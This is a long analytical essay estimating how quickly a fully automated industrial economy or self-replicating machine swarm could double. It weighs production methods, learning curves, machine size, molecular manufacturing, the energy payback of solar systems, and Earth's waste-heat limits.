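Robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of the current wage of the worker they replace, so factories would use more labour and fewer specialised machines. In Binder's central case, half of all industries need less than half as much production equipment per unit of output. This is one of his weakest steps, because he takes estimates of how readily firms swap machines for labour after small wage changes and applies them to a fall of more than 90 percent.

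Old production methods offer better evidence. A steel mill in 1947 might have used fifty workers where a modern one uses five, but it also needed less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder compares input-output tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and finds 97 goods similar enough to compare. For each good, a computer program picks the year whose method best supports growth. It must take the whole method, so a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 buildings and business services. The robots and computers always come from 2017.

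| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without what exists only for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus old methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes above | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Old methods for all 97 goods, plus all the changes except the swap of machines for labour | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

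The third row is the most reliable of the faster estimates, because Binder compares its goods in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The last row adds goods that he can compare only in inflation-adjusted dollars, and it rests on the assumption that the gap between good and average plants was as large in 1947 as it is now. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

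That range is for an economy that still burns fossil fuels, and Binder has not recalculated the effect of poorer ores and dwindling oil. With present-day solar plants, doubling would take at least about 1.1 years, so four to eight months is plausible only while fossil fuels last or with much better solar power.

All these gains happen only once. Once every factory uses the best known method, going faster requires new technology. Binder's results imply a shorter starting doubling time, t₀, but leave k unknown. They also overlap with the experience curve, since switching to better methods is one way costs fall, so an estimate that counted both in full would count some improvements twice.

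### Why the experience curve might not hold

Binder's historical tables also give a reason to doubt that cheaper products mean faster copying. Over seven decades of manufacturing experience since 1947, the growth rate the economy could reach if labour were free has more than halved, because firms mostly learned to replace workers with machinery. This made workers more productive but increased the equipment needed for each unit of output, and only the equipment matters in an automated economy.

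Engineers in an automated economy would have the opposite incentive, to use more labour to save equipment. They might find plenty of savings that nobody has looked for. But past experience curves measure progress towards a different goal, so Forethought's range of one to five doublings is a weak guide to how fast engineers would find these savings.

#### Learning takes time as well as production

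Past data often cannot show whether costs fell because factories made more or because researchers had more time. If an industry doubles its total production every 5 years and halves its costs every 15, an experience curve in which costs halve with every three doublings of production (k = 3) fits the data perfectly, but so does a rule that costs halve every 15 years regardless of production.

If production drives learning, a swarm whose first doubling takes one year completes 60 doublings in about 6 years. If time drives it, the swarm needs about 34 years, completing 15 doublings in the first 15 years, 30 in the next 15, and the last 15 in almost 4 more.

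The truth probably lies in between. A swarm could build thousands of test rigs and run experiments in parallel, but it could not find out in a week whether a bearing lasts a year. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours criticises a standard economic model of research because it sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In that model, a sudden enough increase in their number makes technology improve arbitrarily fast. The speaker also rejects the opposite view, that progress depends entirely on laboratory equipment and automating research achieves nothing.

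Short-lived equipment would help, since a machine designed to last one year needs only a year of testing. But a swarm that doubles every month would double 12 times in that year. It would have to copy designs before they had been tested for a full lifetime, or improve them more slowly than the experience curve predicts.

#### The slowest part sets the pace

An experience curve for robots covers only robots, and Forethought notes that any equipment with a slower curve and no good substitute could hold back growth. Suppose a tenth of the cost of a copy comes from parts that never get cheaper, and the rest follows a curve with k = 3. Starting from a one-year doubling time, 60 doublings then take

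> 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.4 years

instead of 6, and the doubling time can never fall below a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The parts that don't improve start as 10 percent of the cost and end as nearly all of it.

Mature industries are likely to improve slowly at first because they already have so much experience. If an industry's cumulative output is 30 times its current annual output, and annual output now doubles every year, the cumulative total takes about four and a half years to double. Manufacturers have made humanoid robots in large numbers for only a few years, so the total for robots would double in months. Robots would therefore get cheaper well before steel did. A small lunar factory would add almost nothing to the world's experience of making steel, though running it could still provide a lot of experience with its unfamiliar machines.

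The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result for automation as a whole. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth therefore speeds up as machines take over more tasks, but in their model it does so very slowly, because the tasks people still do limit overall growth. Full automation would remove those tasks, so this limit matters most for a swarm that still needs people for some jobs, though a machine that improves slowly could also limit growth.

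#### Human researchers drove past improvements

Some of the ideas behind these cost reductions came from universities, suppliers and customers, whose work has become harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* says that falling research productivity would seem to severely undercut forecasts of explosive growth that rely on research speeding up further research. It also reports Erdil and Besiroglu's counterargument that growth can still accelerate if the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

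The whole-economy value of k already includes this difficulty, since it comes from the same research by Bloom and colleagues. Human research effort doubles every 13 years, so three doublings take 39 years. A swarm that doubled its number of AI researchers every year would need only three years. But it would have to use part of its output for their computers and experiments, and the AIs would have to be at least as good at research as the people they replaced.

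### Whether AI would learn more from each machine

AI might also learn faster than people. It could record each step in every factory, compare the results and send improvements to every factory at once. If it learned ten times as much from each machine it built, the effect would be the same as building ten times as many machines, or about 3.3 extra doublings of experience.

With k = 3, this would cut the cost of a copy to 46 percent of its starting value, and the limit on total build time would fall from 6 years to 2.8. With k = 5, the limit would fall from 10 years to 6.3. The gain would happen only once, because k would stay the same and each further halving of the cost would still require production to double three or five times.

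AI's learning curve can stay steeper than people's only if its advantage keeps growing. Suppose the two start even, but people must double the number of machines built three times to halve the cost, while AI needs only one and a half doublings. Cutting the cost about a thousandfold would take people 30 doublings and AI 15, so AI would reach the same cost after building about 33,000 times fewer machines.

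Better methods can sometimes produce an advantage that large. An engineer who can calculate the load on a bridge gets it right the first time, where builders without physics might have needed centuries of failures. If AI kept finding methods that powerful, its curve could be steeper for a long time. Designs might also become too complex for people to improve, while AI could still improve them. AI would then get further down the same curve, but no faster.

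A one-time gain is the safer assumption because it requires only that AI learn more from each machine than people do, not that its lead grow indefinitely. Even that gain would be gradual, because the swarm would have to build new equipment before it could use the better designs.

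## Unit size and volume

A swarm might also copy itself faster if its units were smaller. A bacterium can divide every half hour. NASA's proposed lunar factory would be about 10²⁰ times heavier, and its designers allowed a year for it to copy itself. If machines followed the same pattern, smaller units could shorten the doubling time far more than better factory methods would. But small machines are slow at making large things, and a dense mass of them is hard to supply and cool.

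### Why small machines should copy themselves faster

If every part of a machine shrinks to a tenth of its length but still moves at the same speed in metres per second, each movement covers a tenth of the distance and takes a tenth of the time. Making a copy requires the same number of movements as before, so it also takes a tenth of the time. The machine's mass falls to a thousandth, so the copying time is proportional to the cube root of the mass, M^(1/3).

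Small machines also have more surface for their volume. A cube one metre wide has 6 square metres of surface per cubic metre, and a cube one millimetre wide has 6,000. Raw material has to enter through the surface and heat has to leave through it. At the same flow per square metre, the smaller cube can take in its own volume of material in a thousandth of the time.

Hall's *Architectural Considerations* models replication time as the number of assembly steps in a copy divided by the number of steps the machine performs per second. A machine that needs a billion steps and performs a million per second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Adding a second arm wouldn't shorten this time if it also doubled the number of steps, just as doubling every machine in NASA's seed wouldn't shorten its replication time. Shrinking the machine shortens replication time because each step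 gets faster and the number of steps stays the same.

### The trend across organisms and machines

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared the replication times of 126 species and nine artificial systems, covering nearly 20 powers of ten in mass. Their trend line is

> t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. They print the formula without units, but their worked examples use seconds and kilograms, and the line gives sensible results in those units. A bacterium has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, whose fourth root is 1.78 × 10⁻⁴, so t is about 3,200 seconds, or a little under an hour.

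The next table compares the line with other organisms and designs. The observed time for bacteria comes from *Fundamental Scaling Relationships in Additive Manufacturing* (Wirth, Li and colleagues, 2023).

| System | Mass | Time from the trend line | Observed or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 20–30 minutes in ideal conditions |
| Fruit fly | 10⁻⁶ kg | 6.5 days | about 10 days from egg to adult |
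| Auxon, a small robot (proposed) | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| NASA lunar factory (proposed) | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Self-replicating space probe (proposed) | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle write that the three proposed machines all lie close to the line. They do on a chart covering 20 powers of ten, but the lunar factory is ten times faster than the line predicts. At the predicted rate, its 20 doublings would take 200 years instead of 20.

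The line is in effect a fit to living things, because the artificial systems add little evidence. At least four of the nine existed only as designs: the three in the table and a molecular assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed. The only one they describe as demonstrated is a robot that Suthakorn and Chirikjian built from LEGO. They also discuss 3D printers, which are real machines, but they put the printers' "replication" in quotation marks. NASA's designers chose their one-year figure as a trial value, so its position on the chart can't confirm the line.

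Even for living things, Freitas and Merkle mix several kinds of event, using cell division for bacteria, the time to first flowering for trees, and gestation for mammals. Gestation leaves out the time the young take to grow up. Individual species can also be far from the line. For a 300-gram rat, the line gives five months, but a rat's pregnancy lasts about three weeks.

Shrinking a machine to a tenth of its length would make it replicate ten times faster under the cube-root rule, but only 5.6 times faster under the quarter-power fit. One explanation for the quarter power is that organisms distribute energy and materials through branching networks such as blood vessels. Engines and electric motors have no such networks, and their performance scales with the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle leave open which rule self-replicating machines would follow.

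Replication time also depends on factors other than size. The LEGO robot copies itself much faster than expected for its mass because it joins a few ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle list several other factors, including the number of parts, how much processing the raw material needs, and how much of the control and processing happens outside the machine.

They still conclude that only microscopic replicators would make commercial sense. A millionfold expansion takes about 20 replication cycles, which they put at 2 to 20 years for large machines. An investor would have to pay skilled operators throughout that time and end up with an old factory. A replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would need 20,000 seconds for the same expansion, or less than six hours. (They print 200,000 seconds, ten times too long.) The cost of operators would matter much less if AI ran the machines, so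 this argument against large replicators is weaker than it was in 2004.

### Can a machine shop copy itself in five weeks?

Carl Feynman's essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* gives the best-known estimate for a small swarm of ordinary machines. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre wide that weighs 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall works with a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a small oven and other tools. An AI in a distant data centre directs it. People supply about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac builds a second shed and fills it with copies of its own machines.

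Feynman starts by estimating how long a human machinist would take to build another full-size machine shop. He takes the price of the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats the rest as the cost of labour. This gives about a year. A professional machinist agreed with the figure, but Feynman calls this weak evidence.

He then makes three adjustments. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size, so he assumes they work five times as fast. The robot never sleeps, which gives it four times a machinist's working hours. It is also clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time:

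> 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

A unit one-fifth as long has 1/125 of the mass, so the fivefold gain follows the cube-root rule. The quarter-power fit would give a gain of 125^(1/4), or about 3.3, and raise the estimate to about eight weeks. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the one-year figure.

A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* thinks a machine shop would need about five years to copy itself, with much of that time spent on repetitive work such as making screws. Even then, the copy would lack electronics, diamond powder, the special steel for cutting tools and perhaps bearings, because the shop couldn't realistically make them.

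That is a serious objection to Feynman's method, because the price of a lathe reflects how little labour a specialised factory needs to make each screw, and a general-purpose shop would take much longer. Feynman admits that he may have missed some highly productive machines, though he tried to include tools for jobs such as winding motors and rolling screw threads. The table shows the combined effect of the two disagreements, with his other adjustments unchanged.

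| Time for a full-size shop to copy itself | Fivefold gain from size | 3.3-fold gain from size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5 years | 6 months | 9 months |

The starting figure matters far more than the scaling rule. Twenty doublings take two years at five weeks each, but 15 years at nine months each.

The trend line gives about 18 months for a 50-kilogram machine and five years for the full-size shop, which would weigh about 6,250 kilograms. The five-year estimate matches the commenter's guess, but both are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

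The fivefold gain may also be too large, because it applies only to time spent moving. A small robot can carry a part across its workshop faster than a large one can, but cooling a part or waiting for a decision from the data centre may take as long as before. If half the work doesn't speed up, shrinking the workshop makes it only 1.7 times as fast overall, and Feynman's five weeks become about 16.

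Some equipment cannot shrink much. Electric motors and the oven have to be larger relative to the rest of the machine. Small amounts of molten steel lose heat too quickly, and Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One such mill could supply about 15,000 Autofacs, so the swarm would have to double about 14 times using bought steel before it had enough units to use a single mill's full output.

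Feynman expects the swarm to grow from one Autofac to a thousand in a year and to a billion in three. Each new Autofac needs a "starter pack" containing about a kilogram of electronics and other parts that Autofacs can't make. Doubling from half a billion Autofacs to a billion would require half a million tonnes of these packs in about five weeks, so the import limit on NASA's lunar factory would apply to the Autofacs too.

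Another commenter asks what would happen if shops made their own suppliers. If each shop makes one product a week, and every fourth product is a mining or forestry robot instead of a shop, the number of shops grows by 75 percent a week instead of doubling. The doubling time rises only from 7 days to about 8.7. The commenter who suggested five years replies that mining and forestry robots would slow the process considerably more, because they have so many parts.

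### Volume and crowding

A small machine copies itself quickly because its copy is also small. It is slow at making anything else. Wirth and colleagues give a general formula for how long a 3D printer takes to make an object:

> T = kV ÷ (n × r³)

V is the object's volume, r is the width of the smallest block of material the printer places, n is the number of blocks it places at once, and k is roughly the time each placement takes. If k and n stay the same, halving r makes the same object take eight times as long to fill. If the tool instead moves at a constant speed, k halves too, so the object takes four times as long.

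A machine a tenth as long therefore deposits a hundredth as much material per second. But a thousand such machines fit into the space of the original, and together they deposit ten times as much as it does. This gain per unit of volume requires that the machines fill the available space and that each gets enough material and energy.

Wirth and colleagues also work out how long a self-replicating material would take to fill a volume. Apart from constants for shape and packing, their formula is the growth term of the build-time formula, with volumes in place of masses. Their example starts with 100 microbe-sized units, each 5 micrometres wide, that double in number every half hour. To fill a cubic metre, their number has to grow about 8 × 10¹³-fold, which takes 46 doublings, or 23 hours. The paper rounds this to 24 hours, but the caption to one of its charts gives about 10 hours, which doesn't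 fit the formula.

The same 46 doublings would take 33 days at the doubling time Wirth and colleagues give for a mammalian tumour (17 hours), and 19 months at the one they give for bamboo (about 300 hours). For comparison, they calculate that a single print head 5 micrometres wide would need 34,000 years to fill a cubic metre. A hypothetical printer that projected 40 billion points of light at once could do it in 100 hours.

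Wirth and colleagues point out that the 24-hour figure leaves out the supply of nutrients and the removal of waste. No colony of microbes can grow exponentially for more than a few hours without both. Living tissue without vessels depends on diffusion, which limits at least one of its dimensions to about 0.1 millimetres. A small molecule can diffuse that far through water in about ten seconds. The time increases with the square of the distance, so diffusing half a metre to the centre of a cubic metre would take about eight years.

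A simple calculation shows how much this slows growth. Imagine a ball of units in which only the outermost 0.1 millimetres gets nutrients, while the units deeper inside stay where they are and stop dividing. If the outer layer doubles every half hour, it adds about 0.14 millimetres an hour to the ball's radius. A ball of one cubic metre has a radius of 620 millimetres, so reaching it takes

> 620 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 4,400 hours, or about six months

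instead of a day. Growth is no longer exponential, because the radius grows at a constant speed and the volume only with the cube of time.

The swarm could avoid this by spreading out. A cubic metre of units in a layer 0.1 millimetres thick would cover a hectare. It could also grow with pipes running through it, as animals and trees do, but the pipes take up space and the swarm has to build them. According to Wirth and colleagues, complex organisms grow much more slowly than bacteria partly because they have specialised cells and ordered structures.

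Larger machines also become harder to cool when they are packed together. An Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Standing alone, it has to shed about 0.6 kilowatts per square metre through its roof and walls. In a solid block of ten by ten by ten Autofacs, the outer surface would have to shed ten times as much per square metre. Feynman proposes spreading a billion of them over 400,000 square kilometres of Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Each would get 400 square metres, mostly to make room for windmills. They would have plenty of room to cool, but materials would have to travel much further between them.

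### Making large products from small units

A swarm of tiny machines still has to make things people want, such as power stations or full-size robots. An 80-kilogram robot would contain about 80 million fly-sized units, and the swarm would have to put each one in the right place and join it to its neighbours. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, replying to the claim that animals prove fast replication is possible, argues that nobody has seen millions of such units merge without producing too much waste heat.

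Present-day 3D printing can be very slow when the material has fine detail. Wirth and colleagues estimate that a printer might produce material with 10-micrometre features at 10 cubic centimetres an hour at best. At that rate, a car or aircraft part containing 0.1 cubic metres of the material would take more than a year.

Machines of several sizes could avoid most of this delay. Small machines would make small blocks, larger ones would join eight of those into a block twice as wide, and so on up to the finished product. If joining time is proportional to size, each stage takes twice as long as the one before. With a final stage lasting a day, all the stages together take less than

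> 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 days

The swarm would then need machines of every size, and the largest would copy themselves slowly. Feynman proposes doing as much of the copying as possible at the smallest size and building larger Autofacs only at the end. He estimates that twenty doublings would take about two years at one-fifth scale and about ten years at full scale. But this works only for equipment that functions at small scale, which excludes the steel mill.

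Wirth and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for 3D printing. A printer would place coarse blocks containing microbes, along with channels to feed them, and the microbes would grow the fine detail. Wirth and colleagues think the biggest difficulty is getting a self-assembling system to build a chosen shape, and say researchers have only begun to program living cells to do this.

### What living things show

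Organisms are the only existing systems that make their own parts and copy themselves in hours or days. Forethought bases its limit of days or weeks for robots on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in weeks. A population can double faster than one animal grows up because each parent has many offspring. If each female fly lays 400 eggs, half of them female, and all survive, the population grows 200-fold per generation. That is 7.6 doublings, so with a generation of about 12 days, the population doubles roughly every day and a half.

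One commenter on Forethought's estimate objects that evolution was under no pressure to produce the fastest possible replicator, so engineered machines might double even faster than animals. This is a fair point about physical limits, but it is not evidence that engineers could reach those limits soon.

The main reply to the biological comparison is that animals eat food that other organisms have already made, so a fly doesn't have to refine ore or build amino acids from scratch. The Foresight Institute's *Self replicating machines and risk* similarly says that a tiny factory that only assembled ready-made blocks might need just 10 percent of the functions of one that started with simple chemicals.

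Plants are a better comparison, since they need only light, water, air and dissolved minerals. Commenters on Forethought's estimate point to duckweed, a small floating plant that can double within days. Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* that the fastest microalgae double every couple of hours. So living things can copy themselves quickly even without ready-made food. But they get their carbon from the air and their minerals from water, whereas a factory has to extract metals from rock.

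Algae can copy themselves, but they don't make copper wire or steel. Binder argues that algae and anything like them couldn't power an economy, because they can't generate electricity, keep a stable shape at large scale or carry energy over long distances.

A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* answers this with a biological route, proposing engineered animals that double every one to three days on simple feed and take orders from an AI by radio. These "biorobots" could build ordinary mines and factories. The essay itself describes a hypothetical species whose DNA holds the plans for a nuclear power plant or a chip factory.

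Such animals could provide labour very quickly, but by Binder's estimates industry with present-day methods would still take six months to a year to double. Biology would have to replace most of industry's equipment to shorten that to days. The commenter also accepts that this might be possible in principle but happen much later, since an AI running on existing computers might not be able to design the animals.

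### Molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build products molecule by molecule with tiny mechanical arms. His nanofactory, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, would be a self-replicating swarm of specialised molecular devices. If it worked with a wide range of materials, it might replicate as fast as bacteria and make the kinds of products that industry makes.

The published designs are far from that speed. Merkle and Freitas's assembler would have to work at least a thousand times faster to match the trend line for an organism of its size. They think it would still copy itself at least ten times faster than conventional large machinery. They also consider it likely that molecular replicators could eventually be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms, though they would use more power for their size. To also replicate 10 to 100 times faster than organisms,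 the assembler would need to become 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Critics doubt that Drexler's method would work at all. It depends on mechanosynthesis, which means pressing reactive molecules into place with a precisely positioned tool. Random motion constantly knocks molecules about at that scale, and the critics argue that self-assembly, which living cells rely on, suits these conditions better than rigid arms. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* says that Freitas and Merkle's research on building with diamond struggled for years and then petered out because diamond surfaces were so difficult to work with.

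Some of the open questions in an earlier debate were basic. The discussion under *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post about an exchange between Philip Moriarty and Chris Phoenix, includes a dispute about how to attach a single tool molecule to the tip of a microscope probe. A commenter suggests lowering a broken tip onto the molecule so that the two bond at random, which would make a less stable tool but one good enough for experiments. A replicator would have to make such tools reliably, use them to build complete machines, and produce the next set of tools.

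The essay defends molecular machines on the grounds that there are so many possible designs that ruling them all out would take a very strong proof, and that biology uses only a small part of what physics allows. These arguments make it unwise to call molecular replicators impossible, but they don't provide a working design. Without one, nobody can calculate how many assembly steps a replicator would need, its error rate, or how long it would take to make a useful product.

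## The energy budget

Machines of any size need energy to copy themselves, and this sets a minimum time for each copy. If a kilogram of machinery takes E joules to make, and the system can spend p watts on copying for each kilogram of its own mass, then

> minimum replication time = E ÷ p

If a robot takes 50 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram to build and supplies 10 watts per kilogram, it needs 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to supply the energy for a copy of itself. At 1 watt per kilogram, it needs about 1.6 years. These are energy payback times, and the doubling time could be as short as 0.69 times as long, which is 40 days in the first case and 1.1 years in the second.

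The mass in this calculation has to include the power supply. Feynman's 50-kilogram Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, or 60 watts per kilogram. At 50 MJ per kilogram, that is enough energy for a copy in less than ten days, well under his five weeks. But the swarm also has to copy the windmill that powers each Autofac. If the windmill weighed 500 kilograms, the system would have only 5.5 watts per kilogram, and a copy would take at least three and a half months.

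### The energy cost of a kilogram of machinery

Binder's fourth essay compares the energy that industry now uses to make common materials with the thermodynamic minimum, the least energy chemically required to make each material from naturally occurring substances.

| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
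| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon for power switches | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The minimum energy needed to produce copper is negative because oxidising the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. In practice, producing it still takes a lot of energy because miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

The figures for today include the energy that power stations lose as heat, which makes the gap between the columns look larger than it is. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely reduced that.

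Finished equipment falls in a similar range. In Binder's designs, energy divided by mass is about 13 MJ per kilogram for an aluminium smelting pot with its concrete base, 41 for a thin solar panel and 47 for a power converter. So 50 MJ per kilogram is a reasonable round figure for simple machinery, though chips need more because they go through so much processing.

A commenter on Forethought's estimate assumes 100 MJ per kilogram and 1 to 10 watts per kilogram for industry as a whole, and concludes that industry could double in several months to a year. But those inputs give a payback time of four months to three years. Most of that spread comes from the power available per kilogram. Designers have much more room to improve that power than to improve the chemistry, because they can make equipment lighter or run it for more hours.

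### Energy payback time

For a power source, the same calculation gives the energy payback time, which is how long the source takes to produce as much energy as it took to make. A solar panel that took 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

Real panels take much longer to generate the energy used to make them. Binder puts the time at about a year for present-day utility-scale silicon panels, somewhat less than the 1.57 years for his whole solar electricity sector. Published figures also depend on how analysts measure a panel's output. Many count the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, instead of the electricity itself. Such stations lose more than half of their heat, so this method can more than halve the calculated time if the energy used to make the panel was mostly heat.

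Suppose a swarm runs entirely on its own panels and uses all their output to make more panels. With a payback time of one year, its power supply doubles in about eight months. If half the output has to run mines, robots and computers that do other work, doubling takes about 17 months. The swarm must also build the machines that use the electricity. If making them takes as much energy per watt they use as making panels takes per watt they supply, the whole system's payback time is twice that of the panels.

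A small swarm can avoid this limit for a while by drawing on an existing grid. Once it needs more power than the grid can spare, it has to rely on the power from its own panels.

### Why solar power slows an automated economy

Binder calculates payback times for every sector of the American economy, assuming that robots do all the work, factories run around the clock and nobody builds anything only for human workers. He then repeats the calculation for an economy that replaces fossil fuels with electricity from present-day solar plants.

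| Sector | Payback time with current energy sources | Payback time with electricity from solar plants |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Each figure is the time a sector takes to make as much of its own product as its expansion uses, directly or through suppliers. For steel, that includes the steel in the mills and in the machines that make parts for the mills. The whole economy takes longer to expand than any of these figures, because every sector needs the products of many others.

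With current energy sources, the economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. With solar plants, the rate falls to 0.48 a year and doubling takes 17 months. Both estimates assume new equipment works immediately, so construction delays would lengthen the doubling times.

Electricity is the slowest part of the solar economy, but faster power alone would not make the economy double in weeks. Even if energy were free, Binder's economy would grow at about 1.5 a year and take about five and a half months to double, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit its growth.

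### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

A conventional solar panel contains a lot of glass and metal because it has to survive outdoors for 25 years. A fast-growing swarm does better with short-lived equipment, so Binder designs a power system in which every component lasts a year and weighs as little as possible.

The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well even when very thin, turn 25 percent of the sunlight into electricity. Averaged over day and night at a sunny site, and after losses from dust and heat, a square metre delivers

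> 200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts

Making a square metre of solar panel takes 4.1 MJ, which the panel generates in a little over a day. Most of the energy needed to build a complete system goes into cables, converters, transmission lines and batteries. A system that can deliver electricity 1,000 kilometres away and at night takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it.

This still leaves out the energy used to build the factories. When a system grows at a rate g, its machines have an average age of only 1/g, so the energy spent on building each machine has to be recovered from a short period of output. Binder accounts for this using each machine's break-even time, which is how long it must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy embodied in the machine. An aluminium smelting pot embodies 2.6 million MJ and produces metal embodying 62 million MJ a year, so it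 breaks even after about 16 days.

A production step that adds t days to the payback time, using a machine with a break-even time of b days, then contributes t × (1 + gb) days. Adding up all the steps gives

> g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where 154 is the sum of t × b over every step. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Without the factories it would be about seven.

| Design | Energy payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
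|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The delays in the last column are the time needed to process materials and build the plants. If materials also spend up to twelve days in transit at every link of the supply chain, the designs still take only ten days to a month to double.

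Even if making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the long-distance system with storage would need 3.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Allowing for processing delays but not for factories, it could double no faster than about every four days. A system that used its power on site and only by day could double in just under a day. Molecular machines would face the same limits if they stored power overnight or sent it across a country. If they did everything locally, Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days.

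#### What the design takes for granted

Binder describes the system as not especially sophisticated, given plenty of robot labour. It still relies on several things that nobody has demonstrated:

- **Solar cells:** Manufacturers do not yet make the double-layer perovskite cells at scale. Laboratory cells have reached 28 percent efficiency, but the design needs large sheets that keep working outdoors for a year.
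- **Batteries:** The design stores power by turning iron ore into iron and letting it rust again. One of the catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. A simpler substitute would lower the share of energy recovered from 55 to 50 percent, so failure here would cost little.
- **Factories:** Binder asked Anthropic's Claude to work out the lightest workable plant for each of 36 processes and how long it would take to build. Most take two to three weeks, and the hottest take up to five.
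- **Everything else:** Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains than solar panels do. Binder thinks they could be the tighter limit, but they are much harder to calculate from physics.

The construction times look the most doubtful, since even Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days. But if every plant in Binder's equations takes 168 days to build, the doubling time of the long-distance system with storage rises only from 16 days to about a month. He gets 32 days, without delays, if the plants need as much equipment as today's factories. If construction were slow and the plants also needed that much equipment, doubling would take longer, but probably still months rather than years.

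Rare elements would run short sooner than his summary suggests. He writes that known reserves of caesium and iodine would last until about 100 terawatts, a few doublings of world power, but the amounts in his table imply that they would run out at 60 to 70 terawatts, less than two doublings from today's 18. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and a different type of solar cell might not need caesium. Copper reserves would last until about 1,100 terawatts, when panels would cover nearly a fifth of all land.

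The design is good evidence that solar power need not limit a swarm to one doubling a year. It is much weaker evidence that a whole swarm could double in weeks, because by Binder's own calculation, present-day industry would take at least five months to double even if energy were free.

### How much energy Earth can absorb

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts human energy use in 1998 at 1.2 × 10¹³ watts. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a study of planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially, gives about 2 × 10¹³ watts for 2022, so use grew by about 70 percent in 24 years.

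Sunlight delivers roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to Earth, ten thousand times as much as people use. A hundredfold increase in energy use would bring waste heat to 1 percent of sunlight. That is 6.6 doublings, which would take less than seven years if energy use doubled every year.

Earth sheds heat by radiating it, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a 1 percent increase in the heat it has to radiate raises its temperature by about a quarter of a percent. Earth absorbs about 70 percent of incoming sunlight, so waste heat equal to 1 percent of incoming sunlight adds 1.4 percent to the heat it has to radiate. This would warm the planet by about 1°C, before counting feedback from water vapour or melting ice. Waste heat equal to 10 percent of incoming sunlight would warm it by about 10°C, and going from 1 percent to 10 percent takes just 3.3 doublings.

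These figures apply to nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels use energy that was arriving anyway, so they add heat only if they reflect less light than the ground they cover, and the amount depends heavily on where the swarm puts them. On desert that reflects 30 percent of sunlight, a panel that reflects 5 percent adds 50 watts of heat per square metre, more than the 40 watts of electricity it delivers. On dark ground that reflects 10 percent, the same panel adds only 10 watts.

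#### How many robots that would support

Forethought estimates how many humanoid robots Earth's sunlight could power. If robots could use 5 percent of that sunlight, they would have 10¹⁶ watts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so this could power 10¹⁴ equally efficient robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive.

That estimate is generous. Binder's panels would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts if they covered all the land on Earth, so Forethought's robots would also need panels over about 100 million square kilometres of ocean. The budget also covers only the energy to run the robots, not to build them. Building an 80-kilogram robot at 50 MJ per kilogram takes 4,000 MJ, as much as the robot uses in 15 months.

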